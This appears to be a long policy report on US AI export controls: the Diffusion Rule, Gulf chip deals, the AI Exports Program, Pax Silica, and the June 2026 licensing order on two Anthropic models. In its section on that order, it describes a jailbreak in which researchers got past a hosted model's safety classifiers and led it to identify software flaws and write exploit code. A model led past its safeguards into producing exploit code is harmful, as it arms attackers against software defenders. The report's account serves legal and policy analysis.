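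The caps did little to limit the total number of chips, since 120 countries with 49,900 each would have had about six million. They mainly limited how many chips one country could have without an approved operator, which favoured American cloud companies over governments that wanted their own large clusters.

### The licence requirement for model weights

The rule also required a licence to export the unpublished weights of any model trained with 10^26 or more mathematical operations. BIS used this threshold as a stand-in for capability and said it would consider better measures as they appeared.

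The rule included a worked method for counting operations. Each piece of training data costs about two operations per parameter when the model makes its prediction and four more when the training program corrects the parameters. Parameters are the learned numbers that make up the weights. For a model with N parameters and D pieces of data, the total is:

Training operations = 6 × N × D

A model with one trillion parameters would reach 10^26 operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens, or word fragments. BIS also anticipated distillation, in which one model is trained on another's output. A developer that took more than a tenth of a model's training from the unpublished output of a single closed model had to add the operations used to train that closed model to its own total.

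BIS planned to refuse most licence applications for the controlled model weights because a leak could not be undone. Companies from top-tier countries could receive the weights without a licence, even at sites in middle-tier countries, but had to protect them. A version of the foreign direct product rule extended the control to models that foreign developers trained on controlled chips, so a French developer could have needed a US licence to send its own weights to Brazil.

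BIS exempted open-weight models. It knew of none above the threshold at the time, and it judged that their benefits to small companies and independent researchers outweighed the risks. It also exempted any closed model that had taken less training than a developer would need to match the best open-weight model. A Chinese company that released a strong open-weight model would therefore have loosened the US control on American models. This result makes sense if the aim was to withhold only what others could not already get.

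The rule did not restrict hosted access. BIS described user applications and programming interfaces as a way for the whole world to benefit from the strongest models while the weights stayed in secure locations. Seventeen months later, the Commerce Department restricted that kind of access to two Anthropic models.

### Who objected, and why the rule fell

Seventeen of the EU's 27 members were outside the top tier, including Poland, Austria, Portugal, Greece and the three Baltic states. The top tier also excluded Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Several of these countries are close US security partners, and Poland and the Baltic states are NATO allies that border Russia.

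On the day of the announcement, two senior members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, issued a joint statement of concern. They argued that all of the EU should be able to buy American AI chips without limits, and that Europe offered the United States an economic opportunity and posed no security risk. The rule also conflicted with the EU's single market, in which a company in Warsaw normally buys on the same terms as one in Berlin.

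An allowance of 49,900 H100s was far more than most of these countries had, so the immediate harm was small. The objection was stronger for future plans. In February 2025 the Commission proposed AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. One such site in Poland would have needed about twice the national cap, which it could have exceeded only if Poland gave the United States security assurances or the operator won approval from BIS.

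US companies objected too. Nvidia stood to lose sales, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned in February 2025 that customers in the middle tier would turn to China if they could not count on American supply.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS mainly cited the burden on industry and the diplomatic damage from giving trading partners second-tier status. The administration promised a replacement but issued no comparable worldwide system.

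BIS made this change in a press release, which left the regulation formally in force. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked the head of Congress's audit office to determine whether the announcement was itself a "rule", the law firm Pillsbury reports. In May 2026 BIS (2026) was still explaining which requirements it was enforcing and which it was not. It formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule only in the regulation of November 2026, as Morrison Foerster explain. One surviving exception lets private companies receive chips for manufacturing, development and storage.

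### The Gulf chip deals

President Trump was in Riyadh on the day BIS abandoned the rule. During his Gulf tour that week, Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, announced large purchases from Nvidia and AMD, starting with 18,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The UAE and the United States announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 would build and American companies would help run.

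Reuters reported a preliminary understanding under which the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. G42 would get a fifth of them, and the rest would go to American companies with data centres in the country. Even if each chip were only as powerful as an H100, one year's imports would be ten times the Diffusion Rule's cap for three years.

In return, the Emirati government promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones, guard against diversion, and finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. These are political promises between governments. The export licence is the binding part of the deals, because BIS can attach conditions to it and punish a company that violates those conditions.

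The licences came slowly. Microsoft received approval in September 2025 to send more chips to its own data centres in the UAE. Two months later the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, subject to security and reporting requirements.

A GB300 has more than twice the TPP of an H100, so either of those approvals exceeded the cap for an entire middle-tier country. But a company that BIS had approved under the Diffusion Rule could have held a comparable amount by 2026. The Gulf deals therefore differed from the rule more in procedure than in quantity. Under the rule, everyone faced the same published terms, while Gulf governments negotiated theirs with the White House and offered investment in return.

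The November 2026 regulation kept later purchases under US government control. It restored the older licence requirements for country groups that include Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

### The American AI Exports Program

The Gulf deals depended on presidential attention. The American AI Exports Program is meant to make such sales routine. It originated in a July 2025 executive order, and the Commerce Department launched it that October, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*.

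The members of the American AI Exports Program are groups of companies, and foreign governments take part only as customers. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) invited companies to form consortia that could offer a "full-stack" package. Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) lists the contents as AI hardware, data-centre storage, models, cybersecurity and applications for particular industries. The program excludes Chinese companies and technology.

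A "pre-set" consortium has a standing package, which the Commerce Department calls a "menu", that US officials can show to buyers around the world. An "on-demand" consortium forms for one deal and has to supply only the layers the customer wants.

Companies that win a place in the programme may get help from US diplomats, priority in export licensing and referrals for federal finance, according to Pillsbury (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia Among More Than Two Dozen* (2026) notes that all this help is conditional. The programme doesn't oblige a foreign buyer to do anything beyond what it signs in a contract or accepts in an export licence.

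American companies submitted 78 applications by the June 2026 deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). That was three times as many as officials had expected, and they warned that they lacked the staff for the growing workload, the news agency IANS reported in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026).

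In November the Commerce Department approved 33 consortia as sellers, one of which includes the software company Salesforce (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). The programme was by then called "American SI Exports", after "super intelligence", the administration's new preferred term for AI. *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (Sina, 2026) reported that applications for individual deals were due to open on 30 November. In early December it was too soon to judge the programme's effect on foreign buyers.

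Before the selection, Sam Winter-Levy and Teddy Tawil (2026) identified a likely weakness in the programme, that it would simply approve deals companies would make anyway. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, they argue that the government should use it to pursue foreign-policy goals instead. Washington could trade licensing priority and diplomatic help for stricter security or the removal of Chinese equipment, but it gets nothing in return if it gives them to a sale that was already going ahead.

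### Pax Silica

The US State Department runs Pax Silica, a partnership that covers the whole AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The partnership aims to make its members less dependent on China. On 12 December 2025 the United States signed the founding declaration with Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom, according to the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026).

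The partnership grew quickly. The UAE signed in January 2026 and India in February, at an AI summit in New Delhi. Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge, said there that the signatories were rejecting "weaponised dependency" (Lokmat Times, *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*, 2026). The partnership had 24 member countries by the time of a Washington summit on 25 June, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). The European Commission signed for the EU the same day, bringing in the 17 member states that the Diffusion Rule had left out of its top tier.

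Members of Pax Silica promise to cooperate, but the declaration gives them no chip quota or exemption from US licensing. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) describes a commitment to work with partners on AI and supply-chain security. *Pax Silica*, from the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, argues that Europe bargains from a weak position because it lacks a common semiconductor policy, even though ASML gives it control of an essential chipmaking machine.

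The State Department has used the partnership for other purposes. In June, nearly three dozen countries signed a separate declaration that favours pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). A country could support that position and still disagree with Washington about whom to sell chips to.

The most practical project so far is "Pax Pass", which is meant to help members ship valuable AI goods through Panama. In August the State Department launched a programme to speed up such trade, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports plans for a $250 million fund and a $50 million cargo-checking project in Panama, without a clear source of finance for either.

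In mid-November ten countries, including the United States and India, signed a further San Francisco Declaration. They agreed to treat protecting critical technology supply chains as a shared task, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the declaration sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions.

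Singapore's experience shows that membership in Pax Silica gives little protection from US export controls. Singapore was one of the first signatories, but at almost the same time as the San Francisco signing, BIS announced the new licence requirement for advanced chips going to Singapore and four other countries. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reported that Singapore's government was left to review the rule after its publication.

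### Influence over partners, or loss of control

US officials argue that exports lead other countries to build on American technology. In a statement from the International Trade Administration, William Kimmitt, the Commerce Department's under secretary for international trade, said the aim was global AI infrastructure built on "American technology, standards, and values". A country whose data centres run on Nvidia chips needs Nvidia's software and, a few years later, its next chips. It then has less reason to buy from Huawei, and Washington can withhold both the software and the chips.

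The best evidence for this argument is G42. The company had close links to China, but by early 2024 it had sold its Chinese holdings and promised to remove Chinese hardware from its systems. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in it, under an agreement that the US and Emirati governments backed. G42 made these concessions while it still needed American approval for the chips it wanted. This suggests that Washington gets its influence from its ability to refuse a sale and should settle the terms before the chips arrive.

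The main evidence on the other side comes from Southeast Asia, where US companies sold chips to data centres and some of the computing power went to Chinese customers. Quartz reported that one question behind the May 2026 BIS guidance was whether Chinese companies had obtained top chips through operations in places such as Malaysia. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that lawmakers are also looking at Megaspeed, a company that reportedly made $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have ended up in China.

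The Diffusion Rule would probably have limited this problem. Any data centre in Malaysia buying more than about 1,700 H100s a year would have needed a licence or approved status, and BIS could have asked about its customers before the chips left. After May 2025 the United States had no such general check on sales to most of the world, and it took 18 months to write a narrower one. The rule would also have treated Poland and Portugal much like Malaysia, although the evidence of diversion came mostly from a few Asian trading hubs. A shorter list of risky destinations, like the one BIS adopted in November 2026, avoids most of the diplomatic friction, but smugglers can move to unlisted countries.

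How much control the United States keeps after a sale also depends on what the partner buys. An American cloud company can cut off a customer in Abu Dhabi within minutes. The US government can't take back chips that a foreign company owns, though they lose value as better ones appear. Stolen model weights stay useful to anyone with enough chips to run them. The reported plan to give American companies four-fifths of the UAE's chips would help keep them under American control, as long as those companies know who is renting from them.

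The new rule on remote access will test the influence argument. If data-centre owners outside China give up large Chinese customers to keep buying from Nvidia, the earlier sales will have given Washington some real leverage.

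## How the United States applied export licensing to a hosted model

In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted hosted access, which the AI Diffusion Rule had left unrestricted. It ordered Anthropic to get an export licence before any foreign national used Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, and it lifted the requirement 18 days later.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations strong models for defending their software. In Fable 5, the public version, smaller AI systems called classifiers monitor conversations and block requests that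 look like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests as well, to leave a margin for error.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, soon found a jailbreak, a way around these safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to US officials, Tech Policy Press reports.

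Accounts of the next step conflict. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an official said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, said that officials had asked the company to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that it had refused. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

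Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required an individual licence for any export of either model and threatened criminal and civil penalties, as News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported. "Export" covered access by foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The requirement would last until BIS sent another letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

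Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. US cloud companies had little reason under export law to build such checks. In an advisory opinion, BIS (2009) had told cloud computing providers that they did not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

Anthropic then tested how much the jailbreak had exposed. Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tried, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit code. If those results are right, the order did not deny foreign hackers any capability that the Amazon report had demonstrated in Fable 5.

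The government could still worry about the bypass, because a broader jailbreak of Fable 5 would give anyone with an account the hacking ability of Mythos 5. Anthropic said no tester had found a "universal" jailbreak of that kind, but it expected someone eventually would.

### The exemption and the withdrawal

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the shutdown. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic described the listed organisations as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Mayer Brown notes that the exemption applied only to Mythos 5. That model had fewer safeguards, but it came back first because the government could choose its users.

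Lutnick withdrew the whole requirement on 30 June, citing a new BIS evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases and sends blocked requests to an older model. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

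The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That makes the order harder to understand, although Anthropic is the only source for their verdict.

According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick relied on three promises from Anthropic when he withdrew the controls: to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. He kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

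Anthropic published a more detailed set of undertakings the same day:

- It will give designated government partners early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that they can test the models and their safeguards before broad release.
- It will notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports with them before publication.
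- It will assign staff and computing power to joint security research.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

Although some of this continued earlier work with the government, a dispute about two models left Anthropic with commitments that cover its future models.

### The legal grounds for the letter

Lutnick's letter of 12 June cited a regulation about foreign military intelligence and a statute about emerging technology.

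The regulation is BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, part of the EAR. Paragraph (a) prohibits anyone from exporting an item without a licence if they know it is intended for military intelligence in a listed country. The listed countries are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, plus heavily sanctioned countries such as Iran and North Korea.

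Paragraph (b) applies regardless of what the exporter knows. BIS may notify a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to such a use or user. Under paragraph (e), officials review the resulting applications with a presumption of denial.

Paragraph (f) defines a military-intelligence "end user" as any intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a country's armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. It defines "end use" more narrowly, as developing, operating or maintaining military equipment in support of such an organisation. The department could more easily rely on the end-user definition. If a GRU officer used Fable 5 to look for flaws in a power company's software, the government would not have to show any link to military equipment.

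The regulation is a poor basis for the order because it requires the risk to come from the listed countries, while the order applied to all foreigners. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require licences worldwide. The government could reply that intelligence officers don't open accounts in their own names. A Russian officer can sign up from Lisbon with a Portuguese identity, so a ban limited to Russians in Russia would miss many of the people it was meant to stop.

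The statute, section 4817 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, isn't limited to particular countries. Under subsection (a), the president leads several agencies in identifying emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. They must consider whether other countries are developing the same technology and whether a control would limit its spread. The process must also include a public comment period.

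Under subsection (b), the commerce secretary controls the technologies that the agencies have identified. The secretary may use interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required". In setting the level of control, the secretary must consider likely users and the countries to which the United States already restricts exports. On a plain reading, an interim letter doesn't replace the earlier step of identifying the technology. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before, so there is no past practice to settle the question.

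Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. According to S&P Global (2026), the reasoning was that the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but don't have to approve an is-informed letter. That is a reasonable answer for section 744.22 but a poor one for section 4817, which requires several agencies to identify a technology before the secretary controls it.

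Citing both provisions doesn't solve the problem with Lutnick's order, which was both quick and worldwide. The regulation allows a quick letter only about military intelligence in certain countries, and the statute allows a worldwide control only after a slower process.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House raised several of these points in a letter on 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked twelve questions, including what evidence supported the military-intelligence finding, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, and who in the administration could restore access.

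### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The government has a strong claim to authority over the model. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, nearly every item in the United States is subject to the EAR, and that would include a model on an American server. But the company needs a licence only if it exports the item, and Fable 5 stays on its server when a customer in Paris asks it a question. When a foreign national in Chicago asks a question, nothing crosses a border, so the government has to rely on the deemed-export rule, which covers the release of technology or source code to a foreign person.

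Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, technology is released when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals the technology, or when people exchange it in speech or writing. Inspection is a poor fit because a Fable 5 user never sees the weights, architecture or source code, as Harvard Law Review points out. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release.

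The government's best argument is that the model's written answers may themselves be controlled technology. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) explains that "technology" in the EAR includes information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, such as equipment and software for cyberattacks. Suppose Fable 5 writes instructions for building such software and a foreigner reads them. An American engineer who emailed the same instructions abroad could need a licence, so Anthropic arguably could too.

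BIS had left this argument open. In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), it found that software is not exported when a foreigner uses it on a US server, but added that "there may be export of technology in this context".

This reasoning covers dangerous answers, but not a translation or a recipe. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that nobody can reliably separate dangerous answers from harmless ones before the model gives them. Rozenshtein therefore thinks the case for a complete ban depends on whether Anthropic's filters work, which the two sides disputed. The letter didn't set out this argument either. According to Mayer Brown, it didn't identify any controlled item that the models would help someone develop or use.

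The government can also cite distillation as a reason to license access to a hosted model. If a foreign rival trains its own model on millions of the hosted model's answers, some of the capability has left the country even though the weights haven't. BIS had already accounted for distillation in the Diffusion Rule's method for counting training operations.

Harvard Law Review argues that a model's answer to a question shouldn't count as a release just because distillation is possible. It points to the deemed-export rule's exclusion for object code, which applies even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code with a lot of work.

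The comparison works well for ordinary users, but less well for a laboratory that is already distilling a model, because extraction is then actually happening. The object-code exclusion also applies only to deemed exports inside the United States. A control on bulk querying by suspected competitors would target distillation far more precisely than a ban on all foreigners.

For users abroad, the strongest objection comes from the BIS opinions on cloud services. In 2009 BIS reasoned that a company renting out computing capacity sends the customer no goods, software or technology, so the service falls outside the EAR. The government could argue that Anthropic differs from that company, which couldn't see what its customers were running and didn't supply the programs. The 2014 opinion is harder to distinguish because it concerned finished software on a US server that takes data from a foreign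 user and returns processed data, much as a chatbot does.

Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic might use the exemption for published software, because Fable 5 was widely available. This argument seems weak because the public could use Fable 5 but couldn't download it, and never had access to Mythos 5. Anthropic would also have to argue that using a model amounts to receiving the software, which would undermine its better argument about cloud services.

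Under the existing rules, some answers from a hosted model could be exports, and a large distillation campaign might be one, but ordinary use probably isn't. The House seems to have agreed that ordinary use isn't covered, since it passed the Remote Access Security Act in January. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could meanwhile put certain models in a temporary control category and publish the technical thresholds. Developers would then know which models the government wanted to control, although BIS would still have to show that access is an export.

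Legion LegalTech, a US legal-technology company, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). The company had built its platform on Fable 5 and claimed a contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the export statute and that the models were "informational materials", which section 4817 places beyond the department's control.

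A week later, Lutnick withdrew the order Legion wanted the court to strike down. The suit has produced no known ruling. Courts can sometimes still review a withdrawn order if the government is likely to repeat it, and Lutnick had expressly kept that option open. But Legion had regained access to Fable 5, so it had much less reason to pay for further litigation.

### How voluntary review became an approval step

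President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, on AI innovation and security, on 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter. The order directs agencies to create a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to a frontier model up to 30 days before release. Developers and officials can also choose "trusted partners" together for early access. The order explicitly avoids licensing, which Sacks opposed because the biggest AI companies could capture the regulator.

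Companies can still skip the voluntary review, but doing so has been much riskier since the June letter. They have seen how fast a competitor lost its two best products. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

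OpenAI cooperated without receiving such a letter. On 26 June, the day of the Mythos 5 exemption, it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and delayed the public launch. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes the group as government-approved. Mayer Brown quotes OpenAI's softer wording, which was that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government.

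The difference matters because a government that approves each customer is effectively licensing the product. In either version, OpenAI held back a finished model because officials asked it to. OpenAI called this a short-term step while the administration worked out a repeatable process. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process wasn't quite what the company considered optimal.

The administration drew up the framework in August but didn't publish it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

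That description fits how companies now behave, since they show a model to the government before release and may limit the release if officials object. The legal requirements are looser than under a true licensing system, because a developer that refuses breaks no law until BIS sends it a letter. Developers also have fewer protections than applicants for a real licence, who can usually read the criteria.

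### The case for speed and the charge of unaccountable licensing

Officials had reasons to move fast. Sacks said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable. Writing a public rule can take months, while a working jailbreak can spread online in a day. Publishing the evidence might have taught other people the technique. The government could also reverse a mistaken ban in weeks, as it did, but nobody can take back stolen data or undo an attack on a hospital. By the end of the episode, Anthropic had blocked the reported technique and promised officials earlier access to future models.

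The ban also created security risks. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift it. Defenders use the same capability as attackers to find flaws, so that they can repair them first. A flaw they missed during those 18 days could lead to irreversible harm.

The official explanations are also not fully consistent. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government hardened its own national-security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. That would be a reason to delay any model with similar hacking skills, jailbroken or not. Yet according to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to control other companies' models the same way.

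Because the Commerce Department published no criteria, it was easy to suspect that the export order was political retaliation, and outsiders can't rule that out. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had put the company on a national-security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. None of this proves retaliation. The jailbreak report came from one of Anthropic's own investors, and Lutnick lifted the controls fairly quickly.

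Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block a release, along with protection against political favouritism. The company objected to the department acting without a transparent process set out in law, not to the power itself. Rozenshtein likewise wants Congress to establish standards and a procedure.

According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), BIS has usually sent is-informed letters about dealings with specific foreign parties and has often followed them with public restrictions. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained at the July hearing that private letters were replacing rules that apply to everyone. Kessler expected more rules on frontier releases but did not think more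 regulation "equates to more national security".

Speed and accountability conflict less than this argument implies. Congress could let BIS act immediately but make its orders expire after 30 days unless officials publish their reasons. Lutnick could have done everything he did in June under such a law.

### What the order meant for allies

The order made no exception for allies. A German hospital needed a licence just as Russia's GRU did, and under section 744.22 its application would have faced the same presumption of denial. The Diffusion Rule would have let companies from top-tier countries receive a model's weights without a licence, but in June 2026 citizens of those countries couldn't even query the hosted model without one.

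Anthropic didn't offer its models in China or Russia, so the foreign users the order cut off were mainly lawful customers in allied countries, which Washington wasn't trying to contain. Some of the people who had checked Fable 5's safeguards also counted as foreign nationals under the order. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, had helped look for weaknesses before the release.

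The exemption of 26 June depended on the user's employer and gave allies no priority over other foreigners. The first organisations on the list were American. As worded, the exemption allowed a Chinese citizen working for a listed US company to use Mythos 5 again, but not the cyber-defence agency of a NATO country. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported uncertainty among allies whose cyber capabilities had suffered from losing access to the model.

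After the United States lifted the licence requirement, foreign defenders could still be waiting for its agreement. On 30 June Anthropic was coordinating with the US government on when to extend Mythos 5 to Glasswing's international partners.

The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", HEAL Security reported. Some European lawmakers called the American power to shut off access a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed AI of its own.

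Section 4817(c) also requires the secretary of state to propose controls on each newly identified technology to the relevant multilateral export-control regimes. If a regime doesn't adopt the control within three years, US officials may decide whether to keep it unilaterally. Allies would thus at least get a formal proposal to discuss, whereas in June they had to ask for exemptions from an order already in force.

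## The proposal to give trusted partners access to US models

Anthropic had begun sharing an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, with organisations outside the United States before the Commerce Department restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026. Three days after the order, at the G7 summit in Évian, diplomats discussed restoring some foreign access through "trusted partners", which are countries, companies or institutions approved to use a model that others can't get.

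### Foreign access before the June order

Project Glasswing started in April 2026 with about 50 organisations, which used Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. By early June they had found more than 10,000 serious ones, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). On 2 June the company announced about 150 more members from over 15 countries, in industries such as power, water, healthcare and communications.

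Glasswing was in effect a trusted-partner scheme run by a company, Anthropic. Anthropic consulted the US government about the scheme's expansion and looked for organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Many were vendors whose software runs inside other organisations, including governments.

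Anthropic did not name the new members or their countries. The Financial Times, citing one person familiar with the matter, listed 15 countries, according to Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners*. The list consists of the four US partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom), eight other European countries, India, Japan and South Korea. TechCrunch's *Anthropic scales Claude Mythos to critical infrastructure in 15 countries* reports that the Financial Times also named several recipients, including the South Korean companies Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom, as well as NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

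ENISA did not yet have Mythos, however, and the EU wanted to study what the model could do. The EU's talks with Anthropic had started badly. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Anthropic had turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, responded that the EU would make sure it got access, if needed, once its AI Office gained enforcement powers in August. Meanwhile, OpenAI was offering the Commission access to its own new model.

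Anthropic made its offer to ENISA after meeting the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reported that the EU first had to set up security safeguards, and that an ENISA official confirmed the agency had no active access. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that the two sides were still working out terms for "secure access". Reports that the US order of 12 June cut ENISA off therefore probably mean that it lost the offer of access, not access it already had.

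Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, reports that the early members Dragos and Cisco, both US companies, kept using Mythos Preview after Anthropic had switched off the newer models for everyone.

### The talks in Évian

Britain was reportedly the first to seek an exemption. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* relays a Telegraph report that Prime Minister Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend before the summit lobbying the White House to restore British access. A source close to President Trump put the chance of an exemption at zero. Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won't let G7 access Anthropic's most advanced AI models* (2026) reproduces a New York Post report in which another US official told the paper that exempting any country, even a G7 ally, would be "completely illogical".

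*US Export Controls Impact on UK Prime Minister's Advocacy* (Miller, 2026) reports that the British government denied Starmer had sought an exemption. The denial concerned the prime minister, so other British officials may still have asked for one. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that US officials thought any relaxation was more likely to apply to the whole world than to one country.

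The trusted-partner idea came up on Monday 15 June, around the summit's opening dinner. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* cites a diplomatic source who told Reuters that representatives of several countries had discussed wider access with US officials, mainly Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. A second source said the partners could be countries or companies. Reuters' first version of the story, published in The Star as *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), described a "limited number" of partners, and a third source expected no statement.

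It's unclear who proposed the scheme. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a 'trusted partners' route to America's top AI models* reports that the allies raised it with Lutnick. The Financial Times, which broke the story, reported that Lutnick had discussed the proposal with European diplomats, according to excerpts in Newsquawk's *The US and Europe have discussed creating a "trusted partner" scheme*. Neither account names the person or country that suggested it. Trump's executive order of 2 June had already used the phrase "trusted partners" for organisations that get a model before its general release.

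President Emmanuel Macron became the proposal's main advocate. According to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026), he led talks with leaders and technology executives on 17 June about using trusted partners to deploy the most advanced models, and had already discussed options with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Macron warned that a US power to switch models off overnight would hurt American AI companies as well as their European customers.

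Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that Europe and the United States would both gain if Europeans could safely use the best models, because the two use each other's technology and have interconnected financial systems. Chancellor Friedrich Merz of Germany wanted the technology's potential to be available to "all countries", which goes well beyond a short list of partners. Diplomatic sources told The National that the conversations were "delicate and evolving".

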